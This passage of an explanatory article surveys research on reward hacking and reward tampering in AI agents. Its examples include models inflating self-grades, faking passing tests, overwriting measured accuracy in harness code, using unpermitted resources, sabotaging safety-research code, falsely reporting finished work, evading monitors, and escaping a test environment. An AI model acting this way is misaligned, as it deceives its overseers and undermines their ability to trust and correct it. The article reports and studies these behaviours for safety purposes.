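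Part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grades had no effect. Letting the grades set the reward added the remaining 0.37.

Structurally, this is tampering with the input to the reward, because the reward program treats the grade as a measure of quality and the model makes the grade inaccurate. But the experimenters had the model fill in the grade, so it did not have to find a way to reach its reward signal or get past any protection. It also did not have to seek reward, because the training method was a policy gradient of the sort in Turner's argument and would have reinforced high grades whatever the model believed. In the self-grading condition, the reward did not depend on the quality of the summaries, so nothing reinforced good ones. Africa and Ting point out that a more capable model might inflate its grades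 even without a direct reward for doing so, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic's next major study on the subject, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), used much more realistic training tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's actual training where those methods worked. The model learned to make failing code appear to pass its tests.

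The experimenters tracked six measures of misbehaviour unrelated to passing tests. All six began to rise around when successful cheating passed 2% of episodes. They did not rise in a comparison run on the same environments, where a penalty discouraged cheating. Learning how to cheat from the documents was not enough to raise them either. When the experimenters asked the finished model to work on code for safety research, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of cases.

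By the causal definition, much of the cheating in this study was tampering. The reward program checked whether the tests had passed, and the model falsified the result instead of writing working code or looking for a badly chosen test. The later sabotage was neither tampering nor gaming, because it did not raise the model's reward. It is better evidence for a change in the model's general character than for a desire for reward.

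One remedy supports that interpretation. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. If exploiting the tests is allowed, doing so does not have to teach the model that it is a rule-breaker. Højmark and colleagues call this remedy partial, since models trained this way can still generalise in undesirable ways.

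*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes two problems that a rising reward can hide. In one task, an agent earned more reward by doing more real work, some of it with resources it had no permission to use. This broke a rule but left the measurement accurate. In another task, the reward came from the agent's own reports on a repair job. As training went on, the reported score approached its maximum while actual repairs declined, which is a clear case of input tampering.

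### Agents that edit their own test harness

A language model's harness is the software that runs the model, supplies its tools and memory, and in some systems scores the results. A self-improving agent repeatedly rewrites this software, tests each new version and keeps the better ones. If the agent can also edit the scoring code, a version can look better because it has changed how its results are measured or recorded.

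*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of an edit in which two lines, among many harmless ones, replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the program saves it. The paper classifies each bad edit by the stage at which it acts (running, evaluating, selecting, recording or passing on a version) and by which of seven obligations it breaks. These obligations include that measurements should support what people infer from them, records should match events, and actions should stay within their permissions.

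One test of whether language models can detect such edits used a model to insert pairs of edits into the records of real runs. The edits in each pair had the same apparent purpose and location, but only one was tampering. GPT 5.6 Luna told them apart with 89.6% accuracy. In a harder task, where it had to find the tampering itself, it found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

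They then used Luna to audit published records from five self-improving systems:

| System | Rounds of change with at least one finding | Average findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The tampering often persisted in the best agent's lineage. The loop keeps versions that score well, so an edit that inflates the score can spread through selection even if it began as a mistake and no version was seeking a high score.

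The audit provides real examples of reward tampering outside experiments designed to produce it, but its percentages overstate how common tampering is. The categories also cover missing components and misattributed records, and they apply regardless of what the agent intended or whether the edit helped it. The real runs have no verified labels. If each clean round contained ten harmless edits, and Luna independently flagged each one by mistake 6.3% of the time, it would flag at least one edit in 48% of clean rounds. Wang and colleagues do show that people who run such systems should keep the scoring code where the agent cannot edit it.

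### How often current models cheat

Most recent measurements count every kind of cheating, not just tampering with a scorer. The security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

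Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. Gray Swan's own page gives the rates for the newest releases from OpenAI and Google, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less than Competitors* (2026), gives those for the Claude models, Grok and the older Gemini:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
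| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary too much between models for cheating to be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. However, the lowest rates are based on very few incidents. A model that cheated in one in five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. A reward-seeking model that recognised the test and knew what its graders wanted would probably also score low.

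Tests on harder problems produced higher rates for OpenAI and Anthropic models a few months earlier. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to *Latest Safety Evaluation Report* (Qiezi, 2026), the institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the task or searched the evaluation software for leaked answers. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of them would not admit it when asked. The models mostly obtained genuine answers by forbidden means and rarely changed how their scores were computed, which is closer to gaming than to reward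 tampering.

Instructions help, but how much depends on why a model cheats. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of cases overall, while the two Claude models followed the specification. The experimenters then added one sentence saying whether the test or the specification had priority. No model cheated or edited the test file in any of 280 further runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The cheating models had often called the tests "the source of truth" in their reasoning, and much of their cheating came from an ambiguity that the user could remove.

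*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Listing the forbidden behaviours and threatening automatic failure reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Ambiguity does not explain the results, since eight models still passed some tasks by cheating and the instructions made cheating more common in four. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure, which is closer to tampering.

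Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it and told the user that the conversion was complete. This is tampering if the user relies on the tests to judge the work. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user complaints, of which 217 concern reward hacking and only 45 concern tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these complaints, and they cannot give a rate without a count of uneventful sessions.

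### Why penalties can favour undetected violations

Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, as OpenAI and Anthropic presumably do in some form. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that these penalties create a new problem. The paper's example is an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

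Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success adds 1, detection subtracts 2, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%. The violation adds 0.5 to the expected reward and subtracts twice the probability of detection, so it increases expected reward whenever that probability is below 25%. If the monitor catches 40% of violations, training at first favours obedience. But if the agent finds by chance a method that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, breaking the rule gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 more expected reward than obeying, and training reinforces the violation.

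Under such rewards, a safety rule becomes an obstacle with a penalty for breaking it, and the agent has no reason to treat the rule as information about what its developers want. Baum argues that training can similarly favour reasoning that arrives at a convenient conclusion, even if no reward depends directly on the reasoning. Separate alignment training may not help, because an agent that can tell when it is in alignment training can learn to follow the rules only then. A better monitor raises the expected penalty for a violation, but further training may then teach the agent to evade it.

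*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* made a similar argument earlier, pointing out that punishment for lying and punishment for getting caught lying look the same to a learner. The argument is also consistent with the behaviour of the REALab agent, which learned to move its reward blocks a little at a time. But an incentive analysis shows only which behaviour would earn more reward. How quickly training finds that behaviour, and how much alignment training counteracts it, are empirical questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each training pressure makes a trait more common, partly because arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative.

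One experiment has produced the effect in language models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained small models on tasks that allowed both hacks a monitor could detect and hacks it could not. With no penalty, the models learned to hack at a high rate. With a penalty for detected hacks, they still hacked at a high rate, but in ways the monitor missed.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, the same researchers (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) let the model learn from detected hacks instead of punishing them. They confine this learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. Detected hacks earn the same reward as undetected ones, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. Deleting the parameters also removed hacks the monitor had missed, while the models kept what they had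 learned about the intended task. The researchers have so far tested this only with small models and simple monitors.
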